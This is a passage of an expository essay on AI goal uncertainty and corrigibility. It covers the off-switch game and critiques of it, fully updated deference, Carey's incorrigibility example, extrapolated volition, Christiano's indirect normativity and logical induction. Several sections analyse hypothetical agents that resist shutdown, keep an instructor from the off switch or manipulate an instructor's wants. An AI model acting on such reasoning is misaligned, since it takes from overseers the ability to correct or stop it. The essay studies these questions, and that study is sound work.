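The slope is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its utility rises. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the utility the robot would expect to lose if corrections were random, and the first is the expected gain from their not being random. As σ shrinks to zero, the first term vanishes, so a robot that is certain of the goal expects only a loss from being overruled by someone who sometimes makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that deferring to a human of bounded rationality is never optimal for a robot without uncertainty. The normal distribution is a simplifying assumption here. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds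 that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

Neth shows that even a small chance of human error can make deferring the worse choice. In his example Rob is more confident about the hotel and puts its utility between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Now suppose that with probability ε Alice's reply is the opposite of what she really prefers, perhaps because the line is bad or she is deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. With the original range of −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking is worth 10, so Rob should defer unless Alice gets it wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. The robot's tolerance for human error depends heavily on its prior. Neth considers this a serious problem for the whole approach,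 which was attractive because designers who could not write down the right utility function would not need to. They may be no better off if they have to write down the right prior instead.

His example also shows how deferring differs from asking. At ε = 0.02, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, but hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. This is consistent with Good's theorem about free information, which covers an agent that learns something and keeps all its options. An agent that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a refusal.

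Neth's second objection concerns the robot's decision rule. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may turn down free information because the information might mislead it, and so may an agent that uses ranges of probability instead of single numbers. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for the possibility that it will update badly. Neth acknowledges that this objection matters only if the robot still chooses for itself after hearing the human's verdict. When a perfectly informed human's decision takes effect automatically, deferring is at least as good as acting whatever the value of U, so even a cautious decision rule gives the robot no reason to avoid it. Human error is therefore the more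 damaging of his two objections.

### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a rational human who shares the robot's payoffs. In its main example, an assistant has code that would delete files from a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0.

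| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code is fairly safe on either version, so the person's veto adds little there. And because the assistant asks only about modern code, the person can infer from a request that the code is modern.

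Garber and colleagues prove that if the person or the assistant knows everything the other knows, the pair loses nothing by letting that one decide alone, even if neither knows the full state of the world. Between these two extremes, they show that the assistant can defer less when the person is better informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the best arrangement has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. They also construct cases in which a less informed assistant defers less.

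These examples show that, contrary to a natural reading of the original theorem, a robot's uncertainty is not enough to make it defer, even to a rational person with the same goal. The person's private knowledge must be worth more to the decision than the robot's. The examples involve one round of play and free human feedback, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often similar cases arise in practice.

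### Learning first and acting alone

The off-switch game leaves out the option of the robot learning what the human knows, after which it might no longer need the human's decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference*, on Arbital, develops this into an objection to using uncertainty about the goal to make an agent accept shutdown.

Yudkowsky's example has three candidate utility functions, so we adapt it to the jade order by adding a third mineral, omphacite. The agent first assigns a probability of one third to each of U₁ (only jadeite counts), U₂ (only nephrite counts) and U₃ (only omphacite counts). It starts making jadeite and sees the instructor heading for the off switch. It infers that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at one half each. If the agent shuts down, the instructor will take over the plant and make seven units of the right mineral by hand.

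As before, the agent could make ten units of one mineral or six each of two. Carrying on with jadeite is worth 0, making only nephrite or only omphacite is worth 5, and splitting the plant between those two is worth 6. Shutting down is worth 7. In general, the agent prefers shutdown to its best compromise when

½ U₂(c) + ½ U₃(c) < ½ U₂(v₂) + ½ U₃(v₃)

Here *c* is the outcome of the compromise, v₂ is what the instructor would make if U₂ were correct, and v₃ is what the instructor would make if U₃ were. Deferring can be worthwhile even if the instructor is less productive than the agent, because the instructor aims at the right target. If the instructor could make only five units, the agent would split the plant instead. More candidates make deferring easier to justify. With ten equally likely minerals and twelve units spread among them, a split would be worth only 1.2, and the agent should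 defer to anyone who could make two units of the right one.

So far this agrees with the off-switch game. But Yudkowsky adds a sixth policy to these five: avoid shutdown, gather evidence until the goal is clear, and then pursue it alone. In the jade case, finding out lowers the payoff by one unit, so the sixth policy is worth 9, more than shutdown. If the agent can foresee that it will later be better placed than the instructor to fill the order, it has a reason to keep the instructor away from the switch even before it learns the answer.

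A fuller copy of the page, *updated deference*, lists the premises behind this step. A Bayesian agent cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it would already have moved them. A sufficiently advanced agent will also be at least as good as people at predicting what it will come to believe, and will act as if it had coherent probabilities and utilities. So if people can tell that the agent will eventually want to run things without them, the agent can tell too, and it will behave accordingly now.

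Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their conclusion. In their model, pressing the switch is the robot's only source of information. They concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The theorem and the objection are therefore compatible.

This result depends on the numbers, however. If finding out meant losing more than three units, the agent would prefer to shut down. A reader commenting on *updated deference* also points out that people who switch off an AI system would probably not go on unaided, but might repair and restart it. An instructor who could do this might get nine or ten units of the right mineral from the plant instead of seven, and the agent would then gain nothing by resisting.

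Arbital argues that making the agent believe it cannot learn the goal from watching people would not restore deference, because it would also remove the agent's reason to defer. The agent defers because it expects the instructor to make nephrite if nephrite is right and omphacite if omphacite is right, so it could learn the answer by seeing which one the instructor makes. If the instructor would instead do the same thing in either case, such as make five units of each, watching would reveal nothing, but the agent could do better by making six of each itself. If no observation of any kind could settle the matter, the agent would act on the average of the remaining candidates, as with the sealed coin.

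This argument does not cover cases where people's behaviour would be informative only after the agent was switched off, for instance because the instructor will not touch the plant while it is running. But a designer who relied on such a case would have to make sure that the agent could not learn the same thing by asking, reading old orders or testing a stone.

### Whether the agent's prior includes the true goal

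Russell and Yudkowsky debated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). One of Russell's replies is that the off-switch theorem applies to any action, including "keep observing". So unless the agent is certain that observing is harmless, it should announce its plan to stay on and learn, and let people veto that plan.

The numbers in the jade example support his claim. Staying on to learn is worth 9 and shutdown is worth 7, so the plan is worth 2 more than shutdown whichever mineral is right, and the veto has no value, as in the last row of the hotel table. Now suppose the agent sees a 10 per cent chance that staying on would do damage that the instructor knows about, making it 10 worse than shutdown. Going ahead with the plan is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 more than shutdown, while deferring is worth 1.8 more, so the agent should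 once again defer. Whether it resists depends on whether it thinks the instructor might have a good reason to stop it.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain only about the colour. Once people tell it they like red, their horror at the project gives it no reason to stop, because every goal it considers possible involves paperclips.

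Russell answers that this could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to every goal without paperclips. On his view, the fault lies in the prior, and fully updated deference is not a separate problem. If the prior includes the true goal and the agent reasons well, it will refuse to shut down only when it has concluded that shutdown would be worse for people by their own standards, and if it is right, they have no reason to complain.

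That is a good answer to the paperclip example, but including the true goal in the prior is not always enough. For example, no amount of behaviour could settle the earlier choice between a goal and its exact opposite. An agent can also learn the wrong goal even with a good prior if its model of how people act is poor. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which such errors led to large mistakes in the inferred reward, although better models reduced them.

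*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a faulty model. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without being told what that reward is. In the example, a parameter θ, which only the human knows, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1. The robot has the right probabilities for θ, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. With 2 + 52θ in its code, the robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing it learns about θ from the human can change that preference.

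The human loses 50 in the 5 per cent of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. No other case can yield more than 2, so the expected payoff is negative whatever orders the human gives. An off switch does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. The expected payoff is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the losses return if the faulty robot can get around the switch.

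In Carey's example, a robot is uncertain about its goal, and the human has exactly the information it lacks. The robot still does not defer, because the mistake is in a part of the goal that it does not doubt. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a flawless prior and reward function.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how accurate a learned goal has to be. Russell points out that if the agent learns a goal that gives people at least 99.9 per cent of the available utility, they will probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people currently know how to state would produce a goal very far from what they value. He adds that an agent with a perfect rule would not need correcting, but one with a flawed rule would not let anyone repair it.

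The objection shows that once an agent has all the evidence it can usefully get, uncertainty about the goal no longer protects people from a bad learning rule, so designers still have to find a good one. It establishes much less about an agent that is far from that point. Such an agent may defer usefully for years, during which people could improve the rule, provided the agent lets them. This assurance has some value, though it is weaker than the one the off-switch theorem seems to offer.

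### What the human has to know

In every version of the argument, U has a definite value and the human's choice carries information about it. In the sample version of the jade order, an instructor who has had the stone assayed meets this condition. The agent should let that instructor overrule it, at least until it can get the assay report. An instructor who has never tested the stone does not meet the condition, even though they gave the order and own the stone, because their veto would be as likely to stop the right mineral as the wrong one.

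In the program version, an instructor who has already run the program is worth deferring to only because they have finished a calculation that the agent has not. With enough time, the agent could finish it too, without observing anyone.

In the open version, the instructor knows nothing private that would favour either mineral. "Make only jadeite" then has no correct score for the instructor to know, so max(U, 0) is undefined. The agent may still have reasons to leave the choice to the instructor, such as the order being the instructor's, but those reasons do not come from the off-switch theorem.

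## Treating the goal as the result of a calculation not yet done

In the program version of the jade order, the instructor's program determines the right mineral before anyone knows which one it is. Few people state their goals as programs, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that some very important goal concepts, including "right", already work like this. On his view, they name the output of a calculation implicit in the speaker's mind, which the speaker has never finished. Someone could know every relevant fact and still not know what is right, just as they can know the definition of pi without knowing its ten-thousandth digit.

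### Counting apples

Yudkowsky compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. The function "count the apples on the table" takes a physical description of the table and outputs a number. That number is not an extra physical ingredient of the apples, yet an observer can still be wrong about it. If there are six apples and a drug makes the observer see seven, there are still six. Adding an apple changes the number but not the function.

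People can also use a function without knowing what it is. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a brain that automatically labels every group of objects with the remainder left after dividing their number by five. Seventeen objects look "two-ish" to it. Its owner may never have heard of division and may think two-ishness is a physical quality, like electric charge. The owner would be wrong about that, but it would still be true that the seventeen objects are two-ish, and other people could check it.

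Yudkowsky thinks people are in this position with rightness. Their brains compute something and present the result as a quality of acts. The function is far bigger than counting or division, since its output depends on who survived, who is happy, whether people control their own lives, and much else. It also depends on arguments that would change people's minds if they heard them, so their present values only approximate its output.

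### Extrapolating a person

Extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's name for what a person would want if they were better placed to decide. Suppose a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. Someone who brings the lemonade has extrapolated the friend's volition by working out what the friend would want if they knew what was there.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists knowing more facts as one direction of extrapolation and considering more arguments as another. For example, someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Yudkowsky also includes greater self-knowledge and self-control. A campaigner against green shoes, for instance, might lose interest after discovering how much of the campaign came from bitterness towards the people who wear them.

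The extrapolation can't include everything that would change a person's mind. A rotating pattern on a screen might change it by interfering with the brain, without giving the person any reason. The function therefore has to include the person's own standards for telling valid arguments from other things that would change their mind.

On this theory, when a person uses the word "right", it refers to a logical constant, which is the function that results from extrapolating that person's mind as it is at that moment. The person is uncertain what this function is because they cannot carry out the extrapolation.

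### The pill test

Suppose someone took a pill that made them want to kill people. Would killing then be right? Yudkowsky's answer is no. What somebody wants depends on two inputs, a mind and an act. He treats "right" as a function of the act alone, with the speaker's present mind already built in. We can write this as

right(a) = W(m₀, a)

where W(m, a) is how highly a mind m would rate act a after extrapolation, and m₀ is the speaker's actual mind at the time of speaking. When the speaker imagines taking the pill, the imagined person has a different mind, m₁. But the speaker is still using a word defined by m₀, so the imagined killings are still wrong. The person who has taken the pill has not discovered anything about rightness, and now wants something else.

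The test is useful in designing agents. If an agent's goal is to supply whatever the instructor wants at the time of delivery, it has a reason to drug the instructor into wanting the mineral that is easier to make, much as a badly designed value learner has a reason to ask leading questions. Drugging the instructor doesn't help the agent if the goal is determined by the instructor's state of mind when giving the order.

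Facts about a person's brain are still evidence about what that person calls right. If a trustworthy AI studied someone's mind and reported that they would not want to eat cows after long thought, that person would learn something about whether eating cows is right. Similarly, a pocket calculator displaying 56 is evidence about 7 × 8, although tampering with the calculator would not change the product.

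The comparison with a calculator is imperfect because arithmetic provides a standard for calling a calculator broken, whereas on Yudkowsky's theory the mind itself determines which function "right" names. That function can therefore depend on when we examine the mind. Suppose someone's values drift between the ages of twenty and forty, without any argument that their younger self would have accepted. On this theory, "right" named one function for them at twenty and names another at forty. Most people would say that the person had changed their mind about a single question.

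### Two things to find out

An agent with such a goal may be missing facts about the person, which is empirical uncertainty. Even with a complete description of the person, it may not have worked out what the extrapolation yields, which is logical uncertainty. *The Meaning of Right* makes a related distinction about events. Someone might learn that an event was right by discovering that a child had survived, or they might already know all the circumstances and reach the verdict only by following a complicated argument.

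One order can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the instructor wants whichever mineral they would choose after a year of studying jade. The agent thinks it equally likely that the instructor cares most about hardness or about tradition. It has not simulated the year of study for either kind of instructor, but it assigns a probability of 0.9 that one who cares about hardness would choose jadeite, and 0.3 that one who cares about tradition would. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such guesses about a fixed calculation, so the agent needs some method for making them. Its overall probability for jadeite is 0.6. The table uses the payoffs from the original jade order and leaves out the cost of finding out.

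| What the agent finds out before choosing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| What the instructor cares about | 8 |
| What each kind of instructor would choose | 7.36 |
| Both | 10 |

In the second row, the agent makes jadeite for a payoff of 9 or nephrite for a payoff of 7, with equal probability. In the third row, both kinds of instructor turn out to choose the same mineral with probability 0.34, if the two guesses are independent. If they do, the agent scores 10. Otherwise it splits the plant and scores 6. The fact alone is worth 2 and the calculations alone are worth 1.36, but together they are worth 4, because the results of the calculations are more useful to an agent that knows which one applies.

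Asking the instructor would supply the fact but not the result of the calculation, because the instructor has not done the year of study either. The instructor's guess may still be good evidence, as a mathematician's hunch about an unproved theorem can be.

### Christiano's explicit version

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to write down such a goal precisely. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing how to find it. *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the utility of a possible world is how good the speaker would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano turned this process into a mathematical object.

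His definition begins with H, a mathematical description of one person's brain. According to *Superintelligence 21*, part of a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the designers would collect high-resolution data about a real person and define the virtual person as the simplest system that matches the data, so nobody has to write H out by hand. The definition also uses T, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. T is easy to specify because a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, would do.

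The definition then describes what would happen if the virtual person could use T. They could think for as long as they liked, make copies of themselves, and build a pleasant place to work. The process ends by outputting a number, U, and the agent's goal is to make U as high as possible. Although the calculation is fixed, the agent could influence its output, because the virtual person can use T to simulate worlds like ours, including the agent, and make U depend on what the agent does.

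No real computer could run this process, but the agent only needs to reason about its output. Anyone who understands the definition can guess that a virtual copy of a decent person would give torture a low score. An agent capable of the same reasoning would avoid torture long before it knew much else about U. It could also improve its guesses by watching people or asking them questions.

Critics of the proposal doubted that the agent could count on reasoning like this. Suppose the designers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. They then have T search all possible data for the set that matches. Because T has unlimited time, it finds the original data, so U is unchanged. But an agent reading the new definition could no longer work out that U disfavours torture.

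Defenders answered that the agent could ask people, who already understand one another well. Critics replied that the agent would first have to connect the word "torture" to something in the definition of its goal. They also suspected that an agent with limited computing power could not interpret the original brain data. The example shows that a goal can be completely determined and still give an agent almost no guidance.

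On the logical account, an agent investigates its goal by calculating, and it may want more computers for that. If it has not yet worked out that people matter, it has no reason of its own to leave them the resources they need. An agent that is very uncertain about its goal could therefore do great damage while trying to find out what the goal is.

A mistake in the definition is a separate risk. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, points out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may amount to a description of the whole universe. The designers would then have no separate model of the person to put in the virtual environment. More calculation would not help, because even a correct calculation would give the result of the wrong function.

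Christiano thought his proposal was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it would not obviously lead to disaster if an agent pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He later worked on a version that relies on questions about people living in the real world, partly because hypothetical people in very strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions.

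### Whether the question stays open

G. E. Moore's open-question argument is a standard objection to any definition of "good". If "good" meant "what extrapolated volition favours", the question "Is what extrapolated volition favours good?" would be as trivial as "Are bachelors unmarried?" It does not seem trivial, so the two expressions seem to differ in meaning.

Yudkowsky replies that two expressions can name the same thing without this being obvious. It is trivial that 1,001 = 1,001, but most people have to multiply to see that 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. In *The Meaning of Right*, he describes "right" and "that big function" as two pointers to one calculation. Nobody can write out in full what each stands for, but somebody who could would see that they were identical.

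This reply shows that a question can feel open even when the identity holds, but it does not show that the identity holds. A harder case is a person who has followed every step of the finished extrapolation and still doubts that the verdict is right. With the multiplication, checking the steps removes the doubt. If checking the extrapolation does not, the procedure may have left out something that matters to the person, which would make it the wrong procedure by Yudkowsky's own standard.

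AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* similarly argues that a machine that interpreted every moral question as a question about maximising utility would not be making moral judgments, because making them requires being able to wonder whether maximising is right. Christiano's agent cannot wonder whether U is the right goal, though the virtual person can. That person's doubts can affect U, but they cannot change the decision to consult this particular person in this way.

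### Yudkowsky and rigid designation

A rigid designator is a term that names the same thing in every possible world. "George Washington" is usually considered one, but "the first person to climb Everest" is not, since somebody else might have climbed it first. Several philosophers have suggested that Yudkowsky treats "right" as a rigid designator. On their reading, a speaker's idealised desires determine what "right" refers to, but the word refers to the things desired, such as love and friendship. It still refers to those things when the speaker imagines wanting something else, which explains the verdict on the pill.

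Yudkowsky rejected the label. He pointed out that someone who hears the word "numbers" and thinks of Euclidean geometry has attached the sound to a different logical object and has said nothing false. He cared about the object, whatever people called it. He also said that his picture of the world had room for physics and logic, and for designation only if someone could explain it in terms of those two.

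His critics replied, correctly, that he had misunderstood the term. Rigidity concerns what a word picks out in different possible worlds as a given speaker uses it, and other speakers can use the same word for something else. A function with m₀ built in is the same function in every possible world, so "right" is rigid in the standard sense on Yudkowsky's theory.

His indifference to words is reasonable for someone whose own brain already computes the function. It is less helpful to an agent that receives its goal in words from somebody else. That agent has to work out which of many functions the instructor's word refers to, and the correct answer depends on a reference-fixing rule, which the logical account assumes.

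### Moral functionalism and ideal advisors

Yudkowsky's theory closely resembles ideal-advisor theories in academic philosophy, which hold that what is good for a person is roughly what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want for them. *The Meaning of Right* adds an answer to the pill test. If the advisor is an improved version of whoever is being advised, the pill changes the advisor too, so Yudkowsky's theory refers to the speaker's actual mind. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of this kind for machine ethics in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012).

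The philosopher Frank Jackson's moral functionalism starts from a community instead of one mind. Moral words get their meaning from their roles in the moral opinions that people share, once debate and reflection have improved those opinions. "Right" names whatever property fills its role. This easily explains how two people who disagree about what is right can be discussing the same thing. On Yudkowsky's theory, whether they are depends on how closely their functions match. He expects considerable overlap among humans, but thinks that an agent that wants only paperclips does not disagree with people about what is right, because it is not calculating rightness.

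Each of these theories relies on an idealisation, such as being "fully informed", and someone has to decide what it involves.

### Choosing the extrapolation procedure

The phrase "what I would want if I knew more" doesn't specify how the person comes to know more. Christiano's virtual person has unlimited time and a computer that will do anything. They might grow resentful or devote themselves to entertainment. They might also come to care more about hypothetical people after realising that they exist only in a hypothetical.

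*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a different procedure, in which the person has only a few days to answer a question but can consult an oracle about any other question. The oracle gives the answer the person would have reached by the same process if they had started from that other question. This definition refers to itself, so it needs a rule for someone who asks the oracle the original question and copies its reply. Without such a rule, any answer would satisfy the definition.

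These two procedures could give different results, even for the same person. A single procedure could also give different results depending on how it is carried out. Suppose the jade instructor would settle on jadeite after studying the Mesoamerican amulets and then Chinese carving, but on nephrite after studying them in the opposite order. Each course of study has a definite result, and the agent can calculate both. It then knows everything about the instructor and has no calculation left to do, but it still does not know which mineral to make.

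All reasonable procedures might reach similar answers if they ran for long enough. The choice between them would then hardly matter, and the agent could use whichever is easiest to calculate. Such convergence may well occur on some questions, such as whether torture is bad, but it is less likely on questions that thoughtful people still disagree about after years of reflection. *The Meaning of Right* allows for a lack of convergence by identifying ideal morality with what a person would believe after hearing all the arguments only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

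*New year, new research agenda post* proposes another approach, which is to model people in a way that takes account of how they want to be modelled. This would rule out many bad procedures, such as those that use brain-hacking patterns. But the agent also needs a procedure for finding out how people want to be modelled, and different procedures may each win the person's approval. The instructor who studied the amulets first and the one who started with Chinese carving might each conclude that their own order was the sensible one.

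A designer could instead build more theory into the procedure. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* presents a design that would identify the standards a person uses to decide what to value, and even how to decide, and then work out what those standards imply. A questioner preferred Christiano's proposal in one respect, because it assumes less about what morality is. MetaEthical.AI's designers have to answer in advance more of the questions about morality that Christiano's virtual person can settle during the reflection.

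People can also recognise some ways a procedure might fail without running it. If everyone agrees that a virtual person who goes mad from isolation has given the wrong answer, then "right" cannot mean whatever that procedure outputs. Yudkowsky can reply that the correct procedure is the one that avoids all such failures by the person's own standards, but this assumes that those standards single out one procedure. If they are equally compatible with studying the amulets first and studying Chinese carving first, the agent still doesn't know what the instructor's order meant, and no further calculation about the instructor will settle it.

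## Giving probabilities to unproved statements

An agent whose goal depends on an unfinished calculation has to act on a guess about the result, whether it is calculating a distant digit of pi or what an instructor would want after long reflection. Mathematicians make similar guesses, often becoming confident in a conjecture because they have plenty of evidence for it but no proof. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of confidence, so an agent that wants to hedge between the possible results of an unfinished calculation needs a different theory.

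### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why someone might know a computer's algorithm but not its output. The input might depend on a coin toss they didn't see, or the algorithm might compute something they haven't had time to work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even.

Probability theory can represent ignorance of the coin but not of the digit. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the possible worlds in which it is true. The program in the jade order prints the same word in every possible world, so the probability that it prints "jadeite" is 1 if it does and 0 if it prints "nephrite". The agent's credence of one half therefore violates the rules of probability in either case.

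The same conclusion follows from the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. 1 + 1 = 2 implies every other truth of arithmetic, in the sense that there is no possible world where 1 + 1 = 2 is true and the other truth is false. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be just as certain of every true statement about the digits of pi. This requirement is called logical omniscience, and I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

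Scientists can learn from working out what a theory implies. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When general relativity turned out to predict the drift, they counted this as strong evidence for the new theory. A logically omniscient astronomer would already have known what the theory predicted, and so would have learned nothing from the derivation.

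A standard defence of the probability axioms uses Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money however things turn out. Someone whose credences break the axioms will accept such a set. The jade agent thinks 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the program prints "jadeite", and it will buy or sell at that price. Anyone who has run the program can take the winning side, and the agent will then lose in every possible world. By this test, the agent is irrational just because someone else has done a calculation that it has not.

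### Hacking and Gaifman

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a less demanding standard, which replaces what is logically possible with what is possible as far as a particular person knows. Under this standard, a bet that loses in every logically possible world is not foolish if the bettor cannot yet rule out the cases in which it would win. The jade agent may give each word a probability of one half until it has run the program. It may not give each word 0.6, because it already knows that the program prints only one of them. With those probabilities, it would pay $1.20 for a pair of tickets that together return $1.

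On this view, thinking is a way of learning. A student who uses a four-row truth table to check whether a formula is always true can become more confident with each row that comes out true, and certain after the fourth.

In 2004 the philosopher Haim Gaifman gave the idea more structure. In his account, a reasoner with limited powers of deduction assigns probabilities to a limited set of sentences. The probabilities only have to be consistent with the implications the reasoner can deduce among those sentences. When it adds sentences to the set, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation, it may discover new implications and have to revise its probabilities.

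Both repairs allow the agent to be 50 per cent confident that the program will print "jadeite", but they also allow it to be 99 per cent confident. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that loosening the rules until somebody proves an implication does not determine which probabilities are reasonable in the meantime.

There may always be some freedom in choosing probabilities for unproved statements. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017), MacFie models fair bets on such statements and relates these bets to "semi-rigorous proofs", the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's term for arguments that make a theorem very probable without proving it. MacFie argues that these proofs would inevitably involve some subjectivity.

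### Probabilities as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a reasoner by its whole history of guesses instead of by a single one. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.7 for φ on a given day means anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents that day.

A slow deductive process adds theorems to a list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of standard arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees the list, but it has to set prices for many sentences that are not on it yet.

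A trader is a program that places orders each day based on the prices so far. It can run for longer each day, but only within a polynomial limit, such as n² or n³ steps on day n. The size of its orders must also change smoothly with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling.

To measure how well a trader is doing, Garrabrant and colleagues use "worlds" in a loose sense. A world is any way of labelling sentences true or false, even if a long enough proof would show that the labels contradict each other. A world is plausible on day n if it labels every theorem on the list so far as true and obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader's net worth in world W after n days is

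Σ_i Σ_φ (shares of φ bought on day i) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ))

where i runs from 1 to n, W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false, and P_i(φ) is the price of φ on day i. Selling counts as buying a negative number of shares.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day 10, the trader's worst position is on day 9, when it has spent $4.50 on shares that might still be worthless. By day 100 it is $50 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that.

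Some traders can profit even if the deductive process never settles any sentence they buy. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the list contains "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if neither φ nor ψ ever appears on the list by itself.

A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader of this kind exploits the market. This criterion is weaker than the ban on Dutch books. Someone who happens to know a digit of pi can still win a bet, but no efficient strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited sum.

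### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Suppose an instructor sends the jade plant a new program every day. Every program prints "jadeite", though nobody has noticed this. The programs are quick to write but slow to run, so a proof of what program n prints does not arrive until day 2ⁿ. Let φ_n be the sentence "program n prints 'jadeite'". The reasoner gives each of these sentences a probability of 50% until it sees a proof.

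One trader looks at φ_n on day n and buys a share if the price is below 90 cents. It then waits for the proof of φ_n before buying again.

| Day of purchase | Day the proof arrives | Total profit by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | $1.00 |
| 9 | 512 | $1.50 |
| 513 | 2⁵¹³, a number with 155 digits | $2.00 |

The trader never has more than 90 cents at risk, and it makes at least 10 cents on each share. If φ_n cost less than 90 cents on infinitely many of the days n, its profit would have no upper limit, which the criterion forbids. So from some day on, the price of φ_n on day n must stay at 90 cents or more. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below a dollar, so the price tends to $1. The reasoner thus becomes almost certain what program n prints by day n, when the proof is still 2ⁿ − n days away. (Strictly, the trader would have to taper its orders as the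 price approached 90 cents, because orders must change smoothly.)

Garrabrant and colleagues compare giving probabilities to unproved statements with the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims. After verifying enough of them, Hardy can reasonably trust later ones that he cannot prove.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

It is not obvious that any reasoner can meet the criterion, because the traders can see the prices before they place their orders. The three-part algorithm handles this by working out how the traders would respond to every possible set of prices.

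The first part, MarketMaker, looks for prices at which a single trader has nothing to gain. For example, a trader that plans to buy 3 × (0.7 − price) shares of φ will buy below 70 cents, sell above 70 cents, and do neither at exactly 70 cents. With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. By this theorem, any continuous rule that turns each set of prices into another leaves at least one set unchanged. The rule here raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. At prices the rule leaves unchanged, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. MarketMaker searches for prices close enough to these to limit the trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which keeps its total gain below $1.

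Budgeter, the second part, scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than its budget of b dollars in any plausible world. TradingFirm then numbers all the efficient traders and combines them into one, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). These weights ensure that the firm can never lose more than $2.

The algorithm uses MarketMaker to set prices against this firm. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, its weighted profits would grow without limit, while the rest of the firm could lose at most $2, so the firm's profit would also grow without limit. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's profit below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

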